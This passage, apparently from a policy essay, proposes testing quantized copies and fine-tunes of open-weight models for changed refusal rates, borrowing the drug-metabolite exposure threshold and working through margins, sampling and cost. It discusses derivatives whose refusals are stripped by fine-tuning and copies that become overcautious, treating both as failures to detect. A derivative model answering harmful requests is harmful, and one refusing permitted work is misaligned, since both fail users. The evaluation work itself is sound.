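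The same test should include harmless prompts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts hardly changed after 4-bit quantization, from 18.6 to 19.1 percent, but individual models changed a great deal. One version of Qwen2.5 refused 22.4 percentage points more often, and another 15.2 points less often. An equivalence test catches changes in both directions, so a copy can fail because it has become too cautious.

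A 5-point margin isn't suitable for every model. If the original refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and the copy refuses 94 percent, the difference is within the margin, but the copy gives three times as many harmful answers. A 2-point margin would be better for a model that refuses this reliably. The distilled model will probably disagree with the original on many prompts, so showing equivalence would take a large test and perhaps isn't worthwhile. The developer could instead test only whether the distilled model refuses harmful requests almost as often as the original, or more often.

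### Testing the fine-tunes as a group

The 300 fine-tunes have 5 percent of downloads between them. No single one passes either threshold, but together they exceed 10 percent of the original's share. Ignoring them all because each is small would be a mistake, since training on harmless data can remove refusals from any of them. A reasonable plan would test the most popular fine-tunes and a random sample of the rest.

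Testing the top 30 would cover between 51 and 94 percent of fine-tune downloads if this family resembled either of the two adapter counts. If 30 fine-tunes chosen at random from the rest all keep their refusals, the developer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 10 percent of that group have lost theirs. To lower that limit to 5 percent, the developer would need to test about 60 and find that all of them keep their refusals.

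The developer should report each fine-tune's results separately. If 29 fine-tunes refuse 95 percent of harmful requests and one refuses none, the average is still nearly 92 percent, which would hide the failure from the people using that one. The developer would also learn from a few failures which kinds of training data to warn about. If the failures have nothing obvious in common, the developer should probably test more fine-tunes, starting with those that have the most users.

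### Objections to the comparison

Patients can't choose which metabolites their bodies make, but people choose which version of a model to run. They often know too little to be held responsible for that choice. Many pick a 4-bit build because it fits on their computer, accepting slightly worse writing at most, without being told on the download page that the build also refuses less often than the original. Choice also makes shares of use less stable than metabolism, because a popular program can change its default build in an afternoon. The developer would then have to repeat the measurements, but it could also steer people towards a version that has passed its tests, which drug companies can't do with metabolites.

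A much more serious objection is that the most dangerous derivative may have hardly any users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fine-tune without refusals receives 0.1 percent of the requests to a model family, or 1,000 out of a million. If one in five of those is harmful and the fine-tune answers 95 percent of them, it gives 190 harmful answers. The other versions receive 999,000 requests. If one in a thousand of those is harmful and they answer 5 percent of them, they give about 50. A 10 percent rule would not select the fine-tune, even though it accounts for almost four fifths of the harmful answers.

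Changing the 10 percent threshold would not make it a good test for misuse. Exposure is a good guide to accidental harm, because more users means more people at risk. But someone who wants help with a crime will look for a derivative that gives it, however obscure. Toxicology has a partial parallel in reactive metabolites, which drug companies screen for separately. A developer likewise needs a separate worst-case test for misuse that doesn't depend on how many people use a derivative. The 10 percent rule could then cover ordinary users, whom the worst-case test leaves out.

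The timing is also less favourable than it is for drugs. A company can measure metabolites in the first small trials and finish the extra studies before thousands of people take the drug. A developer learns the real shares of use only after releasing the weights, when nobody can recall them. The forecast from earlier models therefore matters more, because the developer can use it to build and test the most likely 4-bit copies while it can still delay the release. Results from after the release are less useful, but they can still help because a warning or a better file can reach the many future users who have not downloaded the build yet. The developer should still measure early, because automatic software accounts for so many later downloads that Longpre and colleagues often count only those from a model's first year.

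Developers can fairly object, as they did to SB 1047, that they don't control what others make. Even their licences have limited effect. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 percent of fine-tunes had a different licence from their parent, and the changes tended towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people to pass on its conditions, but derivatives with a different licence most often had one without such conditions. Derivatives' descriptions were also about half as long as their parents', so information about safety may be lost.

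Testing a public file doesn't require control over it, however. Deciding who should pay is harder, and the answer depends on the derivative. The maker of a quantized copy adds nothing to it on purpose, so the copy resembles a metabolite, and the original developer is a natural choice to test the popular ones. A fine-tune is more like a new product because it depends on data that somebody else selected. Alternatively, the groups that make quantized copies could test them, since they know exactly how they made them. A few large groups could cover much of what people use. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4 percent of downloads of models less than a year old.

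Finally, running a benchmark costs far less than an animal study. Toxicologists need a threshold partly because a two-year rat study is slow, expensive and uses many animals. Giving 685 harmful and 685 harmless prompts to the original and the three largest derivatives in the example would produce 5,480 answers. Testing all 300 fine-tunes the same way would produce 411,000, which is feasible given that Prasad and Pal collected about 322,000 responses for a single study.

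This is a good argument against copying the 10 percent figure. For an automatic test of refusals that takes little computing, a developer could set the threshold at 1 percent, or test every derivative with more than a few thousand downloads. It could keep a higher threshold for tests that need biologists, elaborate simulated tasks or people to check the labels. But testing everything would also take staff time. If each unchanged fine-tune had an 80 percent chance of passing, about 60 of 300 would fail and need investigating. Raising the chance to 95 percent would reduce these false alarms to about 15, but would require roughly 1,040 prompts of each kind instead of 685.
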